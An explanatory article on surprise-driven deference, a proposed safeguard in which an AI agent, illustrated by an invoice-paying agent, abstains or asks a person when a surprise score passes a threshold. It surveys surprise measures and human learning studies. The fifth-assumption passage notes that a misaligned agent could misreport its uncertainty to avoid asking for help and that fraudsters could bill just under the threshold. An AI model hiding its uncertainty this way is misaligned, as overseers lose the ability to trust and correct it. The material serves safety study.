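# Surprise-driven deference: using surprise to make AI agents stop or ask for help

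## The proposal and what it assumes

Surprise-driven deference is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. The agent predicts what it will observe next and measures how wrong the prediction was. If the error is large enough, the agent defers, which means that instead of taking its next action it abstains, asks a person, hands over control or falls back to a state that its designers consider safe.

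The idea draws on statistics, neuroscience and AI safety research, where "surprise" refers to several different quantities. Here, a surprise score is any number that is higher when an observation fits the agent's predictions or beliefs less well. This measurement does not require the agent to feel anything.

### One step of an invoice agent

For example, an agent that pays a supplier's invoices might learn from past ones that the amounts average $1,000, with a standard deviation of $100. It then predicts each new amount using a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, measured in hundreds of dollars. This distribution is the agent's predictive model, a rule that spreads probability over the possible next observations before one arrives.

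An invoice comes in for $1,060. The agent computes a surprise score, which in the simplest version is the number of standard deviations between the amount and the predicted mean. The score is 0.6, below the alarm threshold of 3 that the agent's owner has set for deferring, so the agent pays. The next invoice is for $1,340 and scores 3.4, so the agent holds the payment and sends the invoice to a clerk. The agent observes the amount before any money leaves, so the alarm can still prevent a bad payment. If a robot arm's first odd observation is the sound of breaking glass, the alarm comes too late to prevent the damage.

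The clerk cannot tell from the amount alone what has happened. The supplier may have raised its price, someone may have mistyped a digit, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice. An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to such hidden facts, given what it has observed. Suppose the agent starts with a 2 percent probability that the supplier has moved to a new price averaging $1,300, with the same scatter, and considers no other explanation. After the invoice for $1,340, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) raises that probability to about 86 percent. A simpler agent might hold no such beliefs and only score its predictions.

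### Unfamiliar situations and two kinds of uncertainty

If the supplier really has raised its price, the invoices now follow a different probability distribution from the one the agent learned. Statisticians call this change distribution shift, and data from the new distribution out-of-distribution, or OOD. A situation is unfamiliar if it is unlike those the agent learned from, so what the agent learned may not apply. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes this mathematically, using a distance between situations. It assumes that knowledge carries over well between close situations and less reliably as the distance grows, which it calls local generalization.

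Distribution shift has caused harm. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It also cites a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, which US accident investigators traced partly to the car's inability to identify a person crossing the street outside a crosswalk.

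Unpredictability alone doesn't show that a situation is unfamiliar. The $100 scatter in the invoices might come from small differences in how much the business uses each month, and a thousand more invoices would not reduce it. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and a coin flip is the standard example. Uncertainty about whether the supplier has changed its price is epistemic, meaning that more information, such as a phone call to the supplier, could remove it.

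A useful surprise score has to allow for the randomness the agent already knows about. Measuring surprise in standard deviations does this. If a supplier's invoices average $1,000 with a standard deviation of $400, an invoice for $1,340 scores only 0.85 and the agent pays it. Asking a person also helps less with this kind of randomness, since a clerk can find out about a price change but cannot predict a coin flip any better than the agent can. Plaut argues that an agent should still pass a risky gamble to a supervisor, who may decide that the risk is worth taking.

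### Where the idea comes from

Pattern-recognition programs have long been able to decline a case. A program that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, can set a smudged digit aside for a human sorter rather than label it. Engineers call this the reject option, and its use depends on how the harm from a mistake compares with the effort of a human check. The basic form responds to uncertainty about which label fits. It may miss a coffee stain that resembles a 6, because no other label seems likely. A score for how poorly the stain matches anything the program has learned could help catch it.

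A second source is the study of surprise in brains. In 2022, MIT News reported on experiments with mice in which noradrenaline, a brain chemical, helped the brain learn from surprising outcomes. Noradrenaline comes mostly from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. Other work links cells in the locus coeruleus to novelty and to a shift from known strategies toward exploring new ones. This research supports using surprise as a signal, but it connects that signal to learning and exploration rather than to deference. Engineers added the request for help.

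There is also a broader argument that brains cope well with novelty and are therefore worth copying. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, turned it into a research roadmap. They start from the observation that humans perform robustly in conditions far from their prior experience, explore the world safely and can cooperate. From there they evaluate eight lines of work:

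- building models of sensory systems that predict how neurons respond, and extracting their robust representations
- simulating whole animals, brain and body, from recordings of neural activity and behavior
- simulating nervous systems from the bottom up, neuron by neuron
- building cognitive architectures, which are formal theories of how a mind represents, reasons and decides
- fine-tuning AI systems on brain data
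- training AI on a sequence of tasks that follows the order of evolution
- inferring what the brain's own learning optimizes
- applying neuroscience methods to the inner workings of artificial networks

Mineault and colleagues count caution under novelty among the benefits they hope for. Their definition of robustness includes "knowing what you do not know", and they suggest that better cognitive architectures could produce "appropriate caution in novel situations". But their roadmap makes almost no use of surprise signals, and they do not propose an agent that stops when a surprise score rises. They recommend recording pupil dilation, which tracks attention and surprise, in virtual-reality experiments. They also discuss dopamine neurons, which signal the gap between expected and actual reward. That signal is closely related to surprise, but they want to use it as a clue to what the brain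 finds rewarding.

The roadmap's evidence that copying brains brings robustness is also not very strong yet. In one simulation, a small artificial network trained to withstand inputs altered to fool it stood in for a brain. A second network that imitated its internal activity and its answers reached 62 percent accuracy under attack, up from 45 percent with ordinary training. Training the second network directly on altered inputs gave 68 percent. The roadmap also concedes that humans wage war and judge with bias, and it recommends copying selected properties of the brain rather than the whole.

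Zador, Fellous and colleagues argue this more forcefully in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). (Zador also co-wrote the 2024 roadmap.) They say that AI lacks the "graceful fallback under novelty" that animals show, and that a language model with too little data on a topic fluently makes things up, with no internal signal that anything is wrong. The second claim is too strong. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gives to its top answer helps predict whether that answer is right, and predicts it better in more capable models.

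Zador and colleagues' account of layered control is more useful for deference. Spinal reflexes pull a hand away from pain within milliseconds, while slower parts of the brain plan. They recommend the same division for machines, with simple lower layers that have formal safety guarantees and flexible, learned layers above them. On that model, a fallback has to be fast and safe, but it doesn't have to diagnose the problem.

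### The argument for letting the agent ask

Plaut makes a full case for agents that defer in unfamiliar situations, although he writes about distribution shift and uncertainty rather than surprise. He reasons that developers presumably would not release a system they had seen misbehave in training, so if it misbehaves after release, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. He acknowledges exceptions, such as faults too rare to show up in testing and harm from interactions among agents that are each safe alone.

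Plaut then considers three other remedies and finds each insufficient. The first is to cover every situation in training, but the world changes, and an agent will meet situations that were not possible when it learned. The second is to hope that the agent always generalizes correctly. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase in its way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit everything the robot learned, so more intelligence applied to the same data would not settle the question. The third is to have people watch the agent constantly, which becomes impractical as agents multiply and may be too slow to stop an action. A second AI system could watch instead, but it may fail in the same unfamiliar situations. Plaut favors supervision at the agent's request, with the agent acting cautiously until help arrives.

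The mathematical result behind this starts from a problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Trial and error doesn't help because the agent can't recover from choosing the wrong action. A mentor who can demonstrate the right action lets the agent avoid that mistake.

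Given local generalization and some standard assumptions from learning theory, they prove that an agent can eventually perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Its total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its total number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the per-step average of each shrinks toward zero. Much of the practical difficulty lies in meeting two other conditions of the proof. The agent must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut himself calls unrealistic, and the mentor must always answer before the agent has to act.

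An agent can detect surprise without asking a person for help, and it can ask for help for reasons other than surprise. In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026), a score above the threshold marks a situation as unforeseen, and the agent reasons further with its model of the world until it can bring the score back down. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes an agent that hands a decision to a person when a rule forbids the action, nobody could undo it, or the agent cannot tell whether it is allowed. That agent would send an irreversible payment to the clerk even if the invoice were for an ordinary $1,060. An agent using surprise-driven deference would pay it at once, which saves the clerk a great deal of work but makes safety depend on the score.

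### Five assumptions

The case for the safeguard holds only if five things are true.

1. Unfamiliar situations raise the surprise score. A price rise to $1,300 usually will. A change in the supplier's bank account will not, because this agent predicts only amounts. Plaut reports a similar blind spot in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent call for help, and some established methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did no better as a trigger than asking at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change for them.

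2. Someone can calibrate the threshold so that alarms are neither too many nor too few. Take 1,000 ordinary invoices a month, with amounts that really do follow the bell curve. A threshold of 2 standard deviations sends the clerk about 46 of them a month, and a threshold of 3 about three. A threshold of 4 produces a false alarm roughly once in 16 months, but the agent then pays anything from $600 to $1,400 without a question. Real amounts often include more extreme values than the bell curve allows, and the clerk would then see more alarms than these figures promise.

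3. High surprise marks the places where the agent is likely to err. The score measures a failed prediction, while deference is worth having where the agent's decision would be wrong, and the two can come apart. An invoice for $1,340 may cover a larger order that the business really did place, in which case paying it is correct. A duplicate invoice for exactly $1,000 scores zero, and paying it is a mistake. The safeguard can tolerate some cases of both kinds. It needs errors to be clearly more common above the threshold than below it.

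4. The person or the fallback does better than the agent would have done, and does so in time. A clerk who approves whatever arrives adds a delay and nothing else. Even the proof by Plaut and colleagues promises only that the agent will nearly match its mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. Numbers matter as well, since one person can answer only so many agents. Plaut replies that nobody should use agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, then admits that commercial pressure may override this, which is why he also studies caution without outside help. Doing nothing is a good fallback for an invoice, which can usually wait a day. For a car in fast traffic it could be the most dangerous choice available.

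5. The signal stays honest when someone gains by changing it. A fraudster who knows that the threshold is 3 can bill $1,290. If the agent keeps relearning its average from recent invoices, a patient supplier can raise the price by $20 at a time and perhaps never set off the alarm. The agent itself may also have a reason to keep the score low. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. His answer is that the method belongs in training, where designers can leave the agent unsure of its true objective and so give it a reason to ask. That is little comfort with an agent already in use that has learned to keep quiet, and it does nothing about the fraudster.

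## Ways of measuring surprise

An agent that scores its own predictions needs a formula for the score, and there are many to choose from. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, put ten measures from neuroscience, psychology and machine learning into one mathematical notation. Several measures split into two versions if the agent allows for sudden changes in its environment, which brings the count to 18 definitions. The taxonomy sorts them into four kinds:

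- prediction surprise: how far off the prediction was, or how unlikely the observation was
- change-point detection surprise: how strongly the observation suggests that the environment has changed
- confidence-corrected surprise: how badly the observation clashes with the agent's belief, with more weight if the agent was sure of that belief
- information gain surprise: how much the observation changed the agent's belief

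The invoice agent's score is a prediction surprise, measured in standard deviations from the predicted mean. In the formulas below, y is the new observation and p(y) is the probability of y under the agent's current belief. For a continuous quantity such as an amount of money, p(y) is a probability density, meaning probability per unit.

### Prediction error and Shannon surprise

Prediction error is the difference between the predicted and observed values, either absolute or squared. If the agent predicts a mean invoice of $1,000, a $1,400 invoice has an absolute error of $400 and a $1,050 invoice has an error of $50. The agent needs only a single predicted number to compute this, but unlike a score in standard deviations, the raw error isn't adjusted for how much values are known to vary.

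Shannon surprise, also called surprisal, uses the whole predicted distribution:

Shannon surprise = −ln p(y)

Less likely observations get higher scores. The score is measured in nats when using the natural logarithm and in bits when using a base-2 logarithm. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The agent's bell curve has a density of about 0.000134 at 14, so the $1,400 invoice has a Shannon surprise of about 8.9 nats. The density at 10.5 is about 0.35, which gives 1.04 nats.

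These figures depend on the unit of money. If the agent records amounts in dollars, every density shrinks by a factor of 100 and every score rises by 4.6 nats, to 13.5 and 5.6. In thousands of dollars, the $1,050 invoice scores −1.3. The order of the invoices stays the same, but an alarm threshold of 5 nats stops the $1,050 invoice when amounts are in dollars and lets it through when they are in thousands. A threshold on the Shannon surprise of a continuous quantity is therefore meaningful only when the unit is stated.

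### A die with 1,000 sides

Shannon surprise can also be high when there is nothing to learn. Every roll of a fair 1,000-sided die has probability 0.001 and so carries about 10 bits of surprise, yet someone who knows the die is fair learns nothing from any roll. An agent that asks for help whenever surprise exceeds 9 bits would ask on every roll. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) gives the example of television static, where each frame is extremely improbable but the viewer soon gets bored. Prediction error has a different problem with the die. If the agent predicts the average roll, 500.5, then a 1,000 produces a large error and a 500 a small one, although both are equally likely.

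Now suppose the observer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the die is loaded so that 7 comes up half the time and the other numbers are equally likely. A roll of 7 then has a Shannon surprise of 7.4 bits, and a roll of 412 still has about 10 bits. But the 7 raises the probability that the die is loaded from 1 percent to 83 percent, while the 412 only lowers it to 0.5 percent. The 7 is therefore much more informative about whether the die is loaded, even though its Shannon surprise is lower.

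People also find some equally likely outcomes more surprising than others. Barto and colleagues cite an example from the researcher Günther Palm, in which a lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would astonish people but a draw of 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41 would not. Palm's explanation is that surprise depends on how an observer describes the outcome, and very few draws can be described as simply as the first. An agent's designer also has to choose how to describe events, because the same invoice can be "an invoice for exactly $1,400" or "an invoice above $1,300", and these have very different probabilities.

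### Bayesian surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the agent's belief. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, argue that only data that substantially change an observer's beliefs are surprising, however rare the data may be. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same hypotheses h:

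D(P‖Q) = sum over h of P(h) × ln[P(h) / Q(h)]

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The taxonomy uses this version:

Bayesian surprise = D(old belief‖new belief)

For the suspicious observer, the 7 scores about 2.5 bits and the 412 about 0.003. For someone certain that the die is fair, every roll scores zero. Some researchers put the new belief first in the divergence, which is not symmetric, so their numbers differ somewhat.

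Modirshanechi and colleagues also show that, in an environment without sudden changes, Bayesian surprise can be calculated from Shannon surprise. It equals the observation's Shannon surprise averaged over the agent's hypotheses, weighted by the old belief, minus the observation's overall Shannon surprise. It is large when the hypotheses disagree about how likely the observation was, and zero when they all agree.

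This makes Bayesian surprise fade with experience. Suppose the invoice agent knows that amounts scatter by $100 and has estimated the average from past invoices. If it has seen 10 of them, a $1,400 invoice produces a Bayesian surprise of 0.73 nats. After 1,000 invoices, the same amount produces 0.008 nats, because one more invoice hardly changes the average. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls such an agent "stubborn". Its example is the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long. Under standard Bayesian updating, that one observation would barely have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans.

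That behavior is reasonable in a learner whose world stays the same, but dangerous in an alarm, because the agent that has been running longest would react least to a wildly wrong invoice.

### Confidence-corrected surprise

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, start from the difference between unlikely and unexpected. A driver who parks at a shopping mall beside a green BMW with a 5 in its license plate has met an improbable event, but isn't surprised, having expected nothing in particular. Their measure compares the agent's current belief with the belief of a naive observer who began with no opinion and saw only the new observation:

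confidence-corrected surprise = D(current belief‖naive observer's belief after y)

In one of their examples, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One is fairly sure it will be candidate 1, and another has no view. Both give candidate 2 a probability of 0.25, so if candidate 2 wins, both have a Shannon surprise of 1.4 nats. The confidence-corrected surprise is higher for the colleague who was fairly sure.

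The invoice agent's scores, in nats, show how differently the measures respond to experience:

| Measure | $1,050 after 10 invoices | $1,050 after 1,000 | $1,400 after 10 | $1,400 after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | 1.1 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 0.8 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 11.0 |

Confidence-corrected surprise avoids the stubbornness, but the score for an ordinary $1,050 invoice also climbs, from 0.8 to 3.1, because the agent has become surer of the average. With a fixed threshold, an agent with enough experience would defer on everything, so the owner would have to raise the threshold as the agent learns.

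### Bayes Factor surprise

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, ask how much better the observation would fit if the environment had just changed. They need a reset prior, which is the belief the agent would return to if it had to start over. Writing p₀(y) for the probability of the observation under the reset prior:

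Bayes Factor surprise = p₀(y) / p(y)

Suppose that after a change the invoice agent would treat all amounts from $0 to $10,000 as equally likely. With amounts measured in hundreds of dollars, the reset density is 0.01 across that range. An invoice for $1,400 scores 0.01 / 0.000134, or about 75, so it is about 75 times as probable if something has changed as if nothing has. An invoice for $1,050 scores about 0.028, which is evidence against a change. The score passes 1 at about $1,272. The unit of money cancels out of the ratio, so the scores are the same in dollars or cents.

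A score of 75 multiplies the odds that the agent gave to a change beforehand by 75. If the agent thought there was a 1 percent chance that the price would change with any given invoice, the $1,400 invoice raises that to about 43 percent. Liakoni and colleagues derived the ratio by working out how fast an ideal learner should revise its belief.

### When the measures rank events alike

If one measure of surprise always rises when another does, the two rank observations in the same order. Any threshold on one then has an equivalent on the other, so they are interchangeable as alarms. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove under what conditions this happens.

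If the reset prior makes every possible observation equally likely, Shannon surprise and Bayes Factor surprise rank events in the same order. Squared prediction error gives the same ranking if the prediction is also a bell curve of constant width. For invoices between $0 and $10,000, a Shannon threshold of 5.4 nats, a Bayes Factor threshold of 2.3 and a threshold of 3 standard deviations all stop the same payments. If the agent assumes that sudden changes never happen, the two versions of prediction error become identical, as do the two versions of Shannon surprise and the two versions of Bayesian surprise. Bayesian surprise still differs from Shannon surprise in that case, as the loaded die shows.

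The measures can rank the same observations differently when the agent expects some changes more than others. Suppose this supplier rarely cuts prices, so the reset prior gives a density of 0.03 to an invoice for $1,400 and only 0.002 to one for $600. Both amounts are 4 standard deviations from the mean and equally improbable under the current belief. Bayes Factor surprise is about 224 for the high invoice and 15 for the low one, because the high one is much more probable under the reset prior. If the agent's prediction already includes a 1 percent chance of a change, Shannon surprise reverses the order, with 7.7 nats for the high invoice and 8.8 for the low one. That prediction gives the high invoice a higher density, so it is less surprising in Shannon's sense even though it is better evidence of a change.

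In 11 of the 13 types of experiment in the taxonomy, the reset prior made all observations equally likely, so those experiments cannot show whether a brain signal follows Shannon surprise or Bayes Factor surprise. Liakoni and colleagues propose using a bell-shaped reset prior instead, so that the two measures predict opposite results for errors of the same size on opposite sides of the estimate.

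### Two measures built for traffic

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), researchers at the driverless car company Waymo, wanted to detect surprising behavior on real roads. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, they used a neural network that predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. They had trouble with the existing measures of surprise.

Position is continuous, so to use Shannon surprise they first had to divide the road into small bins, and the score grows without limit as the bins shrink. The score also stays above zero when the most likely outcome occurs, although an earlier experiment had found that people feel no surprise at the most expected event. Their replacement, residual information, measures the gap between the observation and the likeliest outcome:

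residual information = ln[highest value of p / p(y)]

Bin size cancels out of residual information. The most likely outcome always scores zero, and so does every roll of a fair die, because all rolls are equally likely. For a bell curve, residual information is half the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean, so the $1,050 invoice scores 0.125 and the $1,400 one scores 8, whatever the currency unit. Ranking invoices by their distance from the mean in standard deviations therefore gives the same order.

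Wang and colleagues object that finding the highest probability requires an all-knowing oracle. That is true of the real world's probabilities, but an agent needs only the highest probability in its own prediction, which it can usually compute. A more practical weakness is that when a prediction has one sharp peak, even common kinds of outcome can score as very surprising. Suppose half of a supplier's invoices are for exactly $1,000 and the rest are spread evenly, to the cent, between $500 and $1,500. Every invoice for another amount then scores about 11.5 nats, although these make up half of all the invoices.

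The Waymo researchers' second measure, antithesis surprise, is a modified Bayesian surprise. It compares an earlier prediction p(x) with an updated one q(x), both about the same future moment. Comparing predictions can give an earlier warning than comparing positions, because a car that brakes hard changes its predicted position well before its current position looks odd. The trouble with ordinary Bayesian surprise is that it also reacts to unsurprising news. A car on a highway has its turn signal on, and either it is about to change lanes or the driver has forgotten the signal. Learning which is true moves the belief a lot, but both possibilities were within expectations. Antithesis surprise therefore counts only part of the divergence:

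antithesis surprise = integral of q(x) × ln[q(x) / p(x)], taken only where q(x) > p(x) and ln p(x) is below its average under p

The conditions limit the score to outcomes that were unlikely and have become more likely. A car that suddenly stops should add much more to the score than a forgotten turn signal.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried four measures on two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, a car cutting into the next lane and a car braking abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis surprise stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise, as they had intended, while Shannon surprise stayed above zero when it should not have, especially in the braking event. But they chose both events because something surprising happened in them, so the trial gives little evidence about false alarms on ordinary drives. Comparing predictions made closer together in time lowered the peaks, and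 changing how far ahead they predicted had no consistent effect.

They also point out that a surprise may not matter. A car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road doesn't affect what the driver should do next, so an alarm needs a filter for relevance.

Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, later replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two predicted positions are.

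### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The choice of measure depends partly on what the agent can compute. Prediction error requires a single predicted value. Shannon surprise, residual information and Bayes Factor surprise require predicted probabilities. Bayesian and confidence-corrected surprise require a full belief about hidden facts, which a simple agent may not have.

For noticing odd input, the best default is residual information or its close relative, the error in standard deviations. It is near zero when things go as expected and doesn't depend on units. Shannon surprise also works if the unit and the amount of known randomness stay fixed. All three measures rely on the agent's own probabilities, and neural networks sometimes rate novel images as likely. A deeper difficulty, according to Barto and colleagues, is that equating novelty with low probability assumes the system can represent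 every possible observation in advance. This is why the invoice agent misses a changed bank account.

Bayes Factor surprise is the best measure for noticing change, because it compares the old rule with an alternative instead of only measuring how poorly the old rule fits. How well it works depends on the reset prior. A prior that stops at $10,000, taken literally, gives a $15,000 invoice a probability of zero. The most extreme bill then has a Bayes Factor surprise of zero, and the agent pays it. An owner who uses this measure should also keep an alarm for odd input.

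Bayesian surprise comes closest to detecting an agent's ignorance, since it is high when an observation settles something the agent was unsure about. But it covers only the hypotheses the agent already has. For example, an agent might consider only two possibilities, that the price is still $1,000 or that it has risen to $1,300. An invoice for $700 is 3 standard deviations too low, yet it makes this agent more certain that the price hasn't changed, because a price rise explains the invoice even worse. Low Bayesian surprise can therefore mean either that the agent understands the situation or that it has never considered the right explanation.

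Wang and colleagues propose measuring surprise over a run of observations instead. Their measure, mutual information surprise, applies to systems that predict an output from an input, such as an invoice amount from the quantity delivered. Mutual information is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output, and the score is the change in its estimated value after a batch of new data. An unusually large fall suggests that learning has stalled or that the old relationship no longer holds, while an unusually large rise suggests a jump in understanding. The method needs at least two new observations, so it could not stop the first bad payment, but it could warn an owner that the agent can no longer predict a supplier's bills.

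## How surprise should change learning and confidence

An invoice for $1,400 also matters for what the agent should expect next. If the supplier has raised its price, the old invoices are a poor guide and the agent should forget them. If the price is the same, they are still its best evidence. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate exactly what to expect in a world that changes abruptly at unknown moments, called change points, and stays the same in between.

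### Integrating or starting again

Liakoni and colleagues assume a fixed probability p that a change point comes just before any given observation. After a change, the hidden quantity (here the supplier's average price) takes a new value from the reset prior, whatever it was before. They prove that the exact updated belief is then always a mix of two simpler ones:

new belief = (1 − γ) × integrated belief + γ × restarted belief

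The integrated belief adds the new invoice to all the old ones, as if nothing had changed. The restarted belief throws the old invoices away and uses only the new one and the reset prior. The weight γ (gamma) depends on the Bayes Factor surprise S of the new invoice:

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p / (1 − p)

Here m is the prior odds that the price has just changed, and mS is the odds after the agent sees the invoice. Dividing mS by 1 + mS turns those odds into a probability, γ.

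With p at 0.01, γ is again 0.43 for the $1,400 invoice but only about 0.0003 for the $1,050 invoice, so the agent adds the $1,050 invoice to the others.

After the $1,400 invoice, the agent's belief has two peaks. The agent might put a 57 percent chance on an average close to the old one and a 43 percent chance on an average near $1,400, with very little in between. The agent has to keep a separate hypothesis for every point at which the last change might have happened, so after 1,000 invoices it has 1,000 hypotheses. To avoid this growth, Liakoni and colleagues built three approximations that need only a fixed amount of memory. In simulations, these were nearly as accurate as methods that need more computing resources.

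### A simpler rule for changes

Many learning models keep a single estimate and move it by a fraction of each prediction error:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

A fixed learning rate works badly when the world changes. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A learner with a fixed rate predicts well before the jump and poorly just after it. At a rate of 0.1, for instance, its estimate would cover only about 65 percent of the jump in ten days. With a higher rate, the learner would catch up sooner, but its estimate would also shift more with random price changes when the average is stable.

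*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) uses a rule that adjusts the learning rate after every observation. The rule replaces the many-peaked belief with a single bell curve, so the agent has to track only an estimate and its uncertainty. The paper expresses this uncertainty as relative uncertainty, the share of the variance in the agent's prediction that comes from not knowing the true average rather than from ordinary scatter.

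The rule follows from the mix of beliefs above. If nothing has changed, the best estimate moves by the relative uncertainty times the error. If the price has changed and the reset prior is very broad, the best estimate is the new invoice itself, so it moves by the whole error. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

learning rate = change probability + (1 − change probability) × relative uncertainty

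Suppose the agent's relative uncertainty is 0.1. For the $1,400 invoice the learning rate is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.1, or about 0.49, and the estimate moves from $1,000 to about $1,195. For the $1,050 invoice the rate is about 0.1 and the estimate moves by $5.

People adjust their learning in much the same way. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, had 32 people predict a series of numbers, presented as the places where missiles would hit the earth. The numbers came from a bell curve whose mean changed without warning and whose standard deviation was 10 in some blocks and 25 in others. Participants made a new prediction each time, so the researchers could calculate the learning rate directly by dividing the change in prediction by the last error.

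Larger errors led to higher learning rates, and the effect was stronger when the scatter was small. This follows the rule, because an error of 40 is strong evidence of a change if numbers normally vary by 10 and much weaker evidence if they vary by 25. Learning rates jumped right after a change and then gradually fell. *Consistency within change* reports the same pattern in 219 people who did a similar task on two occasions. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people's estimates correlated with the ideal ones at 0.96 when they tracked a magnitude and at 0.80 when they tracked a probability.

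### The opposite rule for outliers

The invoice for $1,400 might instead be an outlier, such as a typing error or a one-off rush order, after which the old price still holds. The agent should then learn less from it than from an ordinary invoice. If the invoice is an outlier, the estimate should stay where it is. If it isn't, the estimate should move by the relative uncertainty times the error. This gives:

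learning rate = relative uncertainty × (1 − outlier probability)

Suppose outliers make up 1 percent of invoices and can be for any amount up to $10,000. The same calculation as before then gives a 0.43 probability that the $1,400 invoice is an outlier, equal to the earlier probability of a change. But the learning rate is only 0.1 × 0.57, or about 0.06, so the estimate moves from $1,000 to $1,023. The invoice has the same surprise score in both cases, but it moves the estimate more than eight times as far when the model allows for changes as when it allows for outliers.

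Nassar and colleagues tested whether people make this distinction. Thirty-nine students placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon at its center. In one condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed except for a 14 percent chance on each shot that it would swing to a random new direction. In the other, its aim drifted slowly, and 14 percent of the balls landed at random points on the circle. Each student faced 240 shots in each condition.

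The effect of surprise on how much people learned from a shot depended strongly on the condition, and surprise alone had no consistent effect. After a surprising shot, people moved the shield further than usual for an error of that size if the cannon was prone to swing, and less far than usual if stray balls were common.

In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) found the same split in 63 people who predicted colors, most clearly in those who predicted best. Participants also had to reproduce each color from memory, and their answers leaned toward the color they had expected. This bias shrank after very surprising colors in both conditions. So people relied less on their expectations to interpret what they saw after both kinds of surprise, even though the two kinds called for opposite changes in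 learning.

That is also the right response for the invoice agent. The old price is not a sound basis for paying the $1,400 invoice, whether the invoice reflects a price change or an error, so the agent can send it to the clerk without determining which. It has to distinguish the two only when deciding how to treat later invoices.

In both experiments, the researchers told participants which condition they were in, and Nassar and colleagues also let them practice with the cannon visible. People can evidently apply the right rule when they know what kind of environment they are in, but an agent in use often won't know. It can't tell from a single invoice, but it usually can from the next one, since a second bill near $1,400 would be an odd coincidence if the first was a typing error.

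### Learning how often the world changes

Both rules need a probability for the rare event before it happens. If the agent thinks the price changes once in 1,000 invoices, the $1,400 invoice has a γ of only 0.07, but if it thinks the price changes once in 10, γ is 0.89. An agent that doesn't know the right figure has to estimate it from experience. Psychologists call this volatility learning, where volatility means how quickly or how often the environment changes.

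In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. During a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. During a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80 percent blue and 80 percent green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. Each color also carried a reward that varied at random and was shown before the choice, so the less likely color was sometimes the better bet.

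The researchers compared people with an ideal Bayesian learner that jointly estimated the probability that blue was correct, how volatile that probability was, and how much the volatility itself varied. People had higher learning rates in the volatile phase, and the ideal learner's rates fell within one standard error of the human averages. The ideal learner also predicted people's choices better than simpler models fitted to those same choices.

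*Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans* (Heilbron and Meyniel, 2019) showed that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Heilbron and Meyniel simulated a "flat" learner that has no concept of a change point and lets old observations fade at a fixed rate. Its measured learning rate also rose after changes, though by less, and was higher on average when changes were frequent. A person whose learning speeds up after a change may therefore not have inferred that anything changed. Heilbron and Meyniel looked at confidence to tell the two kinds of learner apart.

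### What confidence does

A learner's confidence is how tightly its belief concentrates around one value. It is the opposite of relative uncertainty, and *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* writes the change-point rule that way:

learning rate = change probability + (1 − change probability) × (1 − confidence)

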